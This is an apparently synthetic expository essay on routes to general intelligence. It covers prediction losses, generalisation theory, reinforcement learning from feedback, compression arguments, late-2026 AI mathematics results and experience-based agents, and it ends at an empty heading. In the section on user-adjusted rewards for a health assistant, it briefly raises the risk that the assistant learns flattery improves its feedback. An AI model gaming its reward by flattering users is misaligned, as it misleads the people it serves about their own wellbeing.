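# Alternatives to prediction, statistical generalisation and externally set goals as routes to general intelligence

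## The three assumptions behind today's training methods

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, including tasks its makers never had in mind. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Most leading attempts to build AGI now follow the same standard method. Developers train a large neural network to predict data, mostly text. They then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward, and people decide what earns the reward.

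Today's training methods are based on the assumptions that prediction can teach a system most of what it needs to know, that a low average error on familiar kinds of data is the right measure of learning, and that goals should come from outside the system. Some researchers think that general intelligence requires dropping at least one of them.

Researchers disagree about the route to general intelligence partly because they define it differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. François Chollet's definition instead measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and is one of several that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*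 (2026) criticises. A system that has absorbed vast human knowledge could do well by the adult standard but badly by Chollet's.

### Learning by prediction

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining it receives the tokens of a document up to some point and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a document of $N$ tokens, the next-token loss is the average:

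$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(-\log q_k\right)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and $q_k$ is the probability that a model with those parameters assigns to the actual token at position $k$, given the earlier tokens.

Suppose the text is "the kettle began to boil" and the model gives "boil" a probability of 0.5. The loss is then 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61. A model that gave the right token these probabilities at three positions would have an average loss of 1.80, with most of it coming from the 0.01 prediction. Training repeatedly calculates how each parameter affects the loss and adjusts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it.

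Random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats per token. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through an illustration in which a typical language model has a loss of about 2, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.14 on the right token (as a geometric mean). The loss can't fall to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to a reader who knows everything about how they write. The paper also gives an informal account in which, as the loss falls, the model learns word frequencies and grammar first, then facts, relations and idioms, and then higher-level patterns. On this account, once the model has learned the easy regularities, only deeper ones can reduce the loss further.

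The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of six open language models in unusual detail, reports that pretraining used most of the compute. The largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. It then trained with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully.

### Why low training error carries over

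Nobody wants a model that predicts only the documents it has already seen. The reason to expect more comes from statistical learning theory, which György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, set out before criticising its use. Write $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $z$, and $\mu$ for the distribution of examples, meaning the source that determines how often each kind of example turns up. The expected loss is the average over everything the source might produce, and the empirical loss is the average over the $n$ examples in hand:

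$$L_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mu}[\ell(Z,\theta)], \qquad L_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(Z_i,\theta)$$

Developers care about the expected loss but can compute only the empirical loss. If they fix a model before collecting $n$ independent examples, the two losses almost always differ by at most an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many examples shrinks the gap about tenfold.

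Training breaks the condition in that last sentence, because it picks the model after looking at the examples. A large enough model could memorise all of them, reach a very low empirical loss and be useless on anything new. Theorists therefore need some further reason to trust the number, and for language models the most successful one has been compression. Few models have short descriptions, so it would be a surprising coincidence if one of those few fitted a large body of data by luck. One of the simplest results of this type holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

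$$\text{expected loss} - \text{empirical loss} \;\le\; \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log 1/P(h) + \log 1/\delta}{2m}}$$

In this bound $m$ is the number of independent examples, $\Delta$ is the range the loss can take, and $\log 1/P(h)$ is in effect the length of the shortest available description of the model $h$. Finzi and colleagues derive a sharper version for streams of tokens, which are not independent. For their typical model it limits the gap to about 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2. This limit is loose, since the gap in practice is tiny, but a total under 4 is far enough below 11 to rule out mere memorisation.

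*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compress a model by training a student copy on samples of the student's own output, selected by a stronger teacher model, and recording only the selections. The record takes around one bit per parameter and gives the tightest generalisation guarantees so far for models with billions of parameters. These guarantees get tighter as the models grow. The literature therefore now offers an explanation for statistical generalisation in large models.

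These theorems apply only to data from the same source $\mu$. Finzi and colleagues' bound is narrower still, because it redraws each next token but keeps the preceding context from the training data. The theorems don't cover distribution shift, where the data a system meets in use differs from the data it trained on. In a sense, they don't cover rare inputs either, because an input that hardly ever appears adds almost nothing to the average loss, however badly the model handles it. In practice, developers find a benchmark on which the model does poorly, add data to cover it, and retrain. György and colleagues take this cycle as a sign that developers want low worst-case loss, the loss on the hardest valid input, but use a method designed to lower the average.

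### Learning from reward

A model fresh from pretraining continues text. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it may well produce more questions about capitals. Developers usually correct this first with example answers, using the same next-token loss, and then turn to reinforcement learning. The loop, as described by Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, is short. Take a prompt, sample responses from the model, give each a number as its reward, and adjust the parameters so that responses with higher rewards become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

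$$\frac{\bar{R}}{c} - \bar{K}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward that the model's responses earn over a set of prompts, and $\bar{K}$ is a penalty, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty keeps the model from losing its fluency or exploiting flaws in the reward, although many recent recipes for training reasoning models leave it out.

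Rewards commonly come from one of two places. One is human preference, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats at length. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives every response a score, so that the difference in scores predicts the choice:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

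If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the reward model has given the human choice a 73% chance. Its loss, again a negative logarithm, is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31. The reward model is therefore also trained to predict, and what it predicts is human judgement. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used human comparisons on only about 33,000 prompts, and after that the reward model scored responses in place of the raters.

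The other common source of reward is a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct. One problem that Clay and colleagues use is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for a final answer of 117 and 0 for anything else. Verifiers also work for longer tasks. *K2-Horizon* trained five specialist versions of its largest model in settings such as a search engine or a simulated user, used a verifier to score each outcome, and merged the specialists into one model.

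People choose the objective whether a model is trained on human preferences or on checkable answers. With preferences, raters' judgements define what counts as a good response, and developers choose the prompts. With checkable answers, the grading doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but people still choose the problems and write the checker. The model can find new ways to earn reward, but it has no part in deciding what is rewarded.

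The reward stage also depends heavily on the prediction stage. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for producing one exact film quotation and gave no reward for near misses. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did, because it almost never earned the reward. When the reward gave partial credit for getting closer, reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that the original model had practically no chance of producing, but this requires someone to define what counts as closer.

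Lambert reports that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, used only about 5% of its compute after pretraining, and that share has grown quickly in frontier models since.

### Pulling the assumptions apart

The standard training method rests on three assumptions. The first is that lowering prediction error on recorded data supplies most of a system's knowledge. The second is that low expected loss on the training distribution is the right standard of success. The third is that designers or users should set the reward. Each can be rejected without rejecting the others, although the same laboratories hold all three.

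*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) keeps prediction but drops the external score. It proposes systems that start with no knowledge of their environment, receive a stream of ten-bit signals with no assigned meaning, and learn by predicting the next signal. It lists twelve requirements, including that the order of inputs must matter and that the system must apply a rule to an input it has never met. The tests compare copies of a system with one another instead of grading performance on a task. Where a test uses random inputs, the system must pass all 5,000 repetitions. Pretrained language models conflict with the condition of starting without knowledge, because they acquire theirs in a separate training phase.

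As a theory of general intelligence this is unproven, and Šprogar reports a learner, assembled from generic parts and tuned against the tests, that passed all twelve without being intelligent in any meaningful sense. As a demonstration that prediction and external metrics are separable, it works. (A person still decided that the system should predict. What has gone is anybody supplying labels or grades.)

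*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It describes agents that still pursue reward but learn mostly from their own experience, with much less imitation of human data. Other papers are mixed cases. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a pretrained model invents its own programming tasks and its answers are checked by running the code, so the method keeps prediction and the verifier but removes human-written tasks. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) rewards a model for using reasoning to predict the next segment of ordinary text, so the reward comes from prediction itself.

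Researchers use phrases like "departing from prediction" for proposals of very different strength. The mildest is to change what the model predicts. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), for instance, predicts an abstract representation of the data and ignores much of the raw detail, but it still learns by reducing prediction error.

A larger step is to have a system predict the effects of its own actions. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), an agent trains on the states that follow its actions, without any reward. Because the agent caused those states, they provide evidence about interventions (setting a variable rather than observing its value), which a passive record may not provide.

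The most radical position is that prediction is the wrong aim, because a system could forecast well without explaining anything. Evidence for milder departures from today's methods gives this position little support. For example, if predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful, that is a reason to change what the system predicts rather than to give up prediction.

### An early challenge to prediction and reward

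Radical doubts predate large language models. In March 2012 the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel published an essay against a mathematical tradition that bases intelligence on prediction and reward. Solomonoff induction describes an ideal predictor that forecasts a computable process at least as well as any computable agent. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the idea to an ideal agent that earns at least as much reward as any computable agent. Legg and Hutter then defined intelligence, in essence, as the degree to which a system approximates AIXI.

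Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, accepts that prediction and reward fit human and animal life well, and had worked on a more realistic variant of the definition. He objects to extending it to minds far above the human level. Such minds might not experience time as a linear flow, in which case prediction could matter much less to them. Reward-seeking might be "an artifact of early-stage minds living in a primitive condition of material scarcity". He also relays Matt Mahoney's remark that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, yet none looks much like a predictor, and only evolution might pass for a reward-seeker.

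These are weak arguments against any particular training method. Goertzel calls them speculative, proposes no replacement for prediction or reward, and says that people can build human-level AGI without settling the matter. Mahoney's examples also depend on calling the internet intelligent, which a defender of the definition would decline to do. The essay does show that defining intelligence as essentially prediction and reward is a choice open to dispute, so the definition can't be used to prove that every route to general intelligence must involve them.

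The later critics make more practical claims, about how to build or train a system, and most of them accept part of the standard method.

| View | Assumption it drops |
|---|---|
| The standard method is enough | None |
| Learning from an agent's own experience | Prediction of human data as the main source of knowledge; reward stays |
| Predicting abstract representations | Prediction of raw data; prediction itself stays |
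| Conjecture, criticism and causal explanation | Prediction as the aim of learning |
| Exact learning | Statistical generalisation; the rule must hold on every valid input |
| Building programs to meet new tasks | Statistical generalisation; success means solving unfamiliar tasks from a few examples |
| Open-ended search | The externally set goal, in the form of a fixed final objective |
| Agents that set their own goals | The externally set goal; the agent generates and chooses its own |

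## The case that the standard method is enough

Defenders of the standard method claim that predictive pretraining followed by reinforcement learning will produce models as general as people, given more compute, better data and some added parts, but no change of principle. They don't have to claim that today's models are already that general. They argue from information theory that good enough prediction has to capture the structure behind the data. They can also point to the results of late 2026, which arrived years before most forecasters expected them.

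### From prediction to structure

A model that predicts text can also compress it without losing anything, and the size of the compressed file depends directly on the model's loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the link through arithmetic coding, a method from 1976. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece for each possible first symbol, each as wide as the probability the model gives that symbol. It keeps the piece for the symbol that actually comes first, divides that piece in the same way for the second symbol, and continues to the end of the text. It then writes down, in binary, a number inside the last piece. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

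Their example encodes the word "AIXI" in an alphabet of three letters. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to between 0 and 0.45. It then gives I a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. The code for all four letters is 0101010, which is seven bits long.

Each extra bit halves the range a binary number could refer to, so a piece of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits to pin down. The width of the last piece is the product of all the probabilities. For a document of $N$ tokens, where $q_k$ is again the probability of the token that actually came at position $k$, this gives:

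$$\text{code length in bits} \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} -\log_2 q_k \;=\; \frac{N \times \text{loss}}{\ln 2}$$

The approximation is off by at most a bit or two for the whole document. If the model gives "boil" a probability of 0.5, the word takes 1 bit to encode. At 0.9 it takes 0.15 bits, and at 0.01 it takes 6.64. Lowering the loss and shortening the file are therefore the same task. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) states that "learning to compress well is equivalent to language modeling".

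The next step is to show that short codes require structure. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can be shorter, on average, than the entropy of the source, which is the amount of real unpredictability in it. If $p$ is the true distribution of the data and $q$ the model's, the average code length splits in two:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is the entropy, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is zero only when the two match. Any code length above the entropy therefore measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the process that produced the data.

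If the training data includes many sums such as "417 + 388 = 805", a model that treats every digit as equally likely needs 3.3 bits to encode each digit of the answer, or about 10 bits in all, while a model that can add needs almost none. A model could also memorise the answers, but there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a table of them takes far more room than the rule for addition. When room is limited, a model can predict the sums best by learning to add. Defenders of the standard method apply the same reasoning to writing about chemistry or law, where understanding the subject may be the most compact way to predict the next sentence.

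Solomonoff induction is this idea without any limit on computation. It mixes the forecasts of every possible predicting program and gives a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Its probability $S(x)$ for any data $x$ then satisfies

$$-\log_2 S(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

If some 1,000-bit program predicts the data well, Solomonoff induction needs at most 1,000 bits more than that program to encode the data, however long the data runs. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that pretraining on internet-scale data approximates it with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. Adding planning or reinforcement learning would then turn the predictor into an agent. They describe these arguments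 as neither complete nor conclusive.

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues also tested how broadly such a predictor works. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained mainly on text. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, against 32.3% for the general-purpose program gzip. It also compressed patches of photographs to 48.0% and recorded speech to 21.0%, beating the specialised formats for images and sound, PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%). (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.) Small models trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the image files. Chinchilla processed 2,048 bytes at a time and its parameters stayed fixed, so it must have picked up the regularities of each image patch while processing it.

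These figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so counting them makes the "compressed" gigabyte about 140 times larger than the original. This objection weakens when one model is used to compress far more than a gigabyte, because its parameters are counted only once. A sender could also transmit the training program instead of the parameters and let the receiver retrain the model as the data arrives. Delétang and colleagues note that large networks compress better under this method, though they considered it too computationally demanding to try.

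A more serious problem is that code length is a total over all the data. A model can save most of the available bits by learning common regularities and still miss a deep rule that matters in only a few places. If it adds correctly 99 times in 100, its loss on sums will be low, but it hasn't learned addition by a mathematician's standard. The compression argument establishes that training pushes a model towards the structure behind its data, but only tests can show whether a particular model has found it.

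### Prediction, reward and intelligence

A philosophical version of the view holds that intelligence is, to a good approximation, accurate prediction. Its main argument comes from biology. Nerves and muscles take time to work, so an animal that merely reacted would often be too late. A lion, for example, has to anticipate where the antelope will turn. Animals that predict more accurately choose better actions and survive more often.

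On this view, general intelligence is the ability to carry accurate predictions from one context to another by ignoring what is peculiar to each. Audet and colleagues reported in 2016 that city finches were better than country finches at solving problems and at dropping a learned rule when it stopped working. This fits the view, since cities change faster than the countryside. The view also fits language models, which use one set of parameters to predict legal judgments, recipes and computer code.

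An animal's need to stay alive determines which predictions matter and which actions are worth taking, which a forecast alone can't do. In the standard method, reward has this role.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that every ability that makes up intelligence can be explained as a means by which an agent gets more reward. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirt, remember where things go and perhaps persuade people to stop leaving plates out. If the environment is rich enough, maximising even a simple reward requires perception, knowledge, language and social skill, so a powerful enough learner would acquire them all.

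Herbert Roitblat criticised the hypothesis the same year in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*. One of his objections is that it is circular, because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the pursuit of reward. Roitblat compares this to the doctor in Molière who says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue.

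Roitblat also argues that reward can select among options but can't create them. A mouse thrown into a cave won't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, whatever the reward. Even AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without records of human games, relied on its designers for the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves and a method of searching them. Roitblat thinks a general intelligence would have to invent its own representations and methods, and choose its own goals.

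A reader replied below the essay that nobody in the debate assumes a blank slate. Animals inherit a great deal of structure, but survival and reproduction shaped it, and these are themselves a kind of reward. That is a fair point about evolution, but engineers can't wait millions of years. A better reply is that pretraining now supplies the options. In Clay and colleagues' experiment with the film quotation, reward alone worked on a model that already produced the quotation occasionally and failed on one that almost never did. This result supports Roitblat against the claim that reward alone is enough, but it doesn't count against training with prediction first and reward second.

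Critics are right that the definition is circular, but this does not settle the empirical question of whether training on rewards that people can actually specify produces abilities broad enough to matter. In 2021 there was little evidence either way outside games.

### The results of late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof discovered with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

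The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks that also covered the extension of the hypothesis to a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions and finished without errors.

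Few people saw this coming. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. (Many of them rarely update their numbers, so the considered view was probably somewhat earlier.)

The model had expert help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises press reports of months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steered towards the right analogue of it, but adds that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is unclear how much a less expert user could have achieved.

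A result from October is better evidence on that point. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of $n$ variables to satisfy every three-part condition in a list. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that the exponent must always grow in proportion to $n$, which would rule out running times like $2^{\sqrt{n}}$. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on it.

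OpenAI released a refutation by its AI on October 26, with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic then posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reporting that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. The larger question of whether P equals NP remains open.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models trained on prediction and reward can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written. However, they come from a field where a computer can check the answer. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures on its own research, which is messier work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring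 training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers presumably hand over tasks they think an agent might manage, so 46% is not a share of all research work.

### How far the results support the method

The standard method probably produced most of this. Genewein and colleagues describe that method as the current norm, applied to a large transformer (the dominant type of neural network) whose parameters stay fixed during use. They write that over the past year, the stages after general pretraining have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, and then more. Those stages often use artificial reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data. During use, models also reason at length, search through candidate answers and call on tools.

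Outsiders don't know what training data and rewards the laboratories used for the models behind the Riemann and 3-SAT results, how they divided the compute, or whether they added a new ingredient. Open projects such as *K2-Horizon* document the standard recipe in detail, but they can't show what a private laboratory did. The results are therefore strong evidence about what current AI can do and somewhat weaker evidence that the published recipe fully explains them. They don't show that next-token prediction alone would have been enough.

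Genewein and colleagues also report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's standard method falls short of human-level AGI. The missing pieces they name include continual learning (learning during use without losing earlier knowledge), much longer working memory and reliable decisions in interactive settings. A defender of the method can accept this list, because large research groups are working on every item within the existing framework, and Genewein and colleagues class such additions as evolutions of the paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure.

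In the same report, Genewein and colleagues raise a deeper worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. This is the hypothesis that current models can master and recombine concepts that people extracted from the world, but have no mechanism for extracting new ones. For example, they think it very unlikely that a modern model trained on as many tokens as today, but with scientific content only from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

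The Riemann proof doesn't settle this. According to a mathematician whom Torres cites, it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, which fits the hypothesis. But it also contains steps that astonished the expert guiding it, and it will be easier to judge whether any of them amount to new concepts once people understand the proof. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

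### Letting AI find what is missing

Even if general intelligence needs a new idea, as critics argue, the standard method might still be enough, because the systems it produces could find that idea. *From AGI to ASI* describes four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: more scale, paradigm shifts, large groups of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The pathways can run in parallel, and progress on one can help the others. Genewein and colleagues point out that even systems below human level may speed up the search for a replacement for neural networks, if these prove insufficient.

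Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years and is expensive. The same increase in artificial researchers would take 18 times as much effective compute, a measure that combines better hardware (about 1.5 times a year), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). Together, these increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year, so an 18-fold increase would take a little over a year.

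Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, draws a similar lesson from the Riemann proof in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI.

The step from mathematics to AI research is the doubtful one. A proof checker is fast and almost never wrong. A new training method might do poorly in small experiments and show its value only in very expensive ones, and no agreed test measures general intelligence beyond the human level. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall recursive improvement. Even very fast artificial researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

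In September, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three AI researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested that models might excel at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment but fail to carry that ability over to the real world, though Millidge thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, pointed to bottlenecks, since a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive if its judgment is weak or it can't check its own work. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, another AI company, wondered how far transformers plus reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on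 a chip.

Defending the standard method in this way also has drawbacks. If research done by its models reveals that general intelligence requires, say, a different aim of learning, then the critics were right about what intelligence needs, though mistaken about who would discover it. The defence is hard to refute, too, since any failure of the current method can count as a problem for the next generation of models to solve.

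Forecasts from November 2026 show that informed people weigh all this very differently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. A major reason for Patel's change of mind was the speed of progress in mathematics, which is good evidence about AI research only to the extent that research ideas, like proofs, can be checked easily.

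## The case for learning from an agent's own experience

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, think that the standard way of training language models neglects the richest source of knowledge, an agent's own experience. A language model learns what a person would probably write next, but not what will happen after it acts, because it never acts during pretraining. It may have read that doctors recommend swimming for back pain, but when it passes on this advice, it never finds out whether the person's back got better.

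In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton uses speech to illustrate the gap. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the child which movements of the tongue and throat will produce the word. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, adds that copying another speaker's movements exactly would make a different sound, since no two bodies are alike. The child has to try, listen and adjust. Sutton calls language models an amazing breakthrough, but thinks the skilled use of language is at most about a quarter of intelligence.

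### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn from one long stream of experience instead of many separate conversations. Such an agent would carry over what it learned months ago, and could accept a small loss today for a larger gain next year. Besides writing messages, it would run code, use a computer as people do, operate telescopes or laboratory robots, and observe the results.

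The bigger change is in how agents are rewarded. A rater who compares two pieces of advice usually judges them before anyone has followed either. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits performance, because an agent can't learn a strategy whose value the raters fail to see. They want grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. People can still supply these rewards. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward for the recipe, whereas an expert who scores the recipe after only reading it is prejudging it.

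No single measurement is a safe goal for an assistant that serves many users, so Silver and Sutton sketch a reward with two levels. The agent maximises a function of measured signals at the lower level, and the user's feedback adjusts that function at the upper level.

One of their examples is a health assistant whose user wants to get fitter. In a very simple version, the reward could be

$$r = a\,h + b\,s + c\,w$$

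where $h$ is the fall in resting heart rate (in beats per minute), $s$ is the extra sleep per night (in hours), $w$ is the extra walking per day (in thousands of steps), and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network in place of this sum. Suppose that the assistant has tried two plans:

| Plan | $h$ | $s$ | $w$ | Reward if $a=b=c=1$ | Reward if $b$ rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
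| Long walks late in the evening | 2 | −1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Shorter walks at lunchtime | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With equal weights, the assistant recommends evening walks. After a few weeks the user complains of constant tiredness, and the upper level raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 3. Lunchtime walks now score higher, so the assistant recommends those instead. The user never had to judge either plan in advance, and one complaint changed how the assistant evaluates each later day's measurements.

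The proposal still leaves the final judgement to the user, so its own criticism of human raters partly applies to it. A user who feels fine may be getting ill, and an assistant might learn that flattery improves the feedback. Silver and Sutton expect trial and error to correct many bad reward functions gradually, but they do not guarantee perfect alignment. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that their plan leaves the main alignment problem unsolved.

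An agent with this kind of experience could also learn a world model and plan with it. Before suggesting a gym or a health podcast, the assistant would predict how each might affect the user's heart rate, sleep and later replies. It wouldn't have to plan in words, and Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. They add that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond these ideas by testing them against the world. This limit resembles the abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues describe, but Silver and Sutton also propose a way to overcome it, which is for agents to learn from their own experience.

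The main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. About a thousand times as many proofs came from its own experience as from people, although people wrote the first ones and built the checker.

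### A world bigger than the agent

The big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton published in 2024, is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to act in every situation. This implies that an agent can't learn everything it needs in one training run and then safely stop learning. Javed stated the hypothesis in an earlier talk, which the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises.

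A small example shows why this favours continual learning. An agent can represent only straight lines, but the right answer is $x^2$ for values of $x$ from 0 to 10. The best single line (by least squares) has a maximum error of almost 17. If the agent instead refits its line to the one-unit stretch it is currently in, its error never exceeds about 0.17. Its maximum error is a hundred times smaller with the same capacity, but only as long as it keeps learning. An agent that could represent curves would not need to keep learning to be this accurate.

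The argument therefore depends on whether agents can become powerful enough to model their worlds fully. Javed and Sutton think they won't. One of their reasons, cited in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. The world also contains other agents, and Javed points out in the interview that two systems of equal complexity can't fully model each other.

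The opposing view draws on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds roughly that large models converge on the same representation of reality even when they learn from different data. If that is right, training in a wide enough range of generated worlds might teach an agent how the real world works, and it could then act well without further learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* suggests that most people would accept the big world hypothesis for most real problems today, so the dispute is about whether it will stay true.

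Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, try to formalise the hypothesis. They represent the agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, much as a pattern of cells can act as a computer inside Conway's Game of Life, so every agent is smaller than its world, whatever its size. They score the agent on "interactivity", which is high when its behaviour keeps getting more complex but remains predictable from its past experience. In practice, they measure how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction error compared with a baseline agent that has stopped learning.

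In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This result depends on a score that rewards continual adaptation, so it doesn't show that an agent doing accounts or driving a lorry must keep learning to do well. A more practical problem is that deep nonlinear networks, the kind in general use, struggled to keep adapting in the experiments.

### Why networks stop learning

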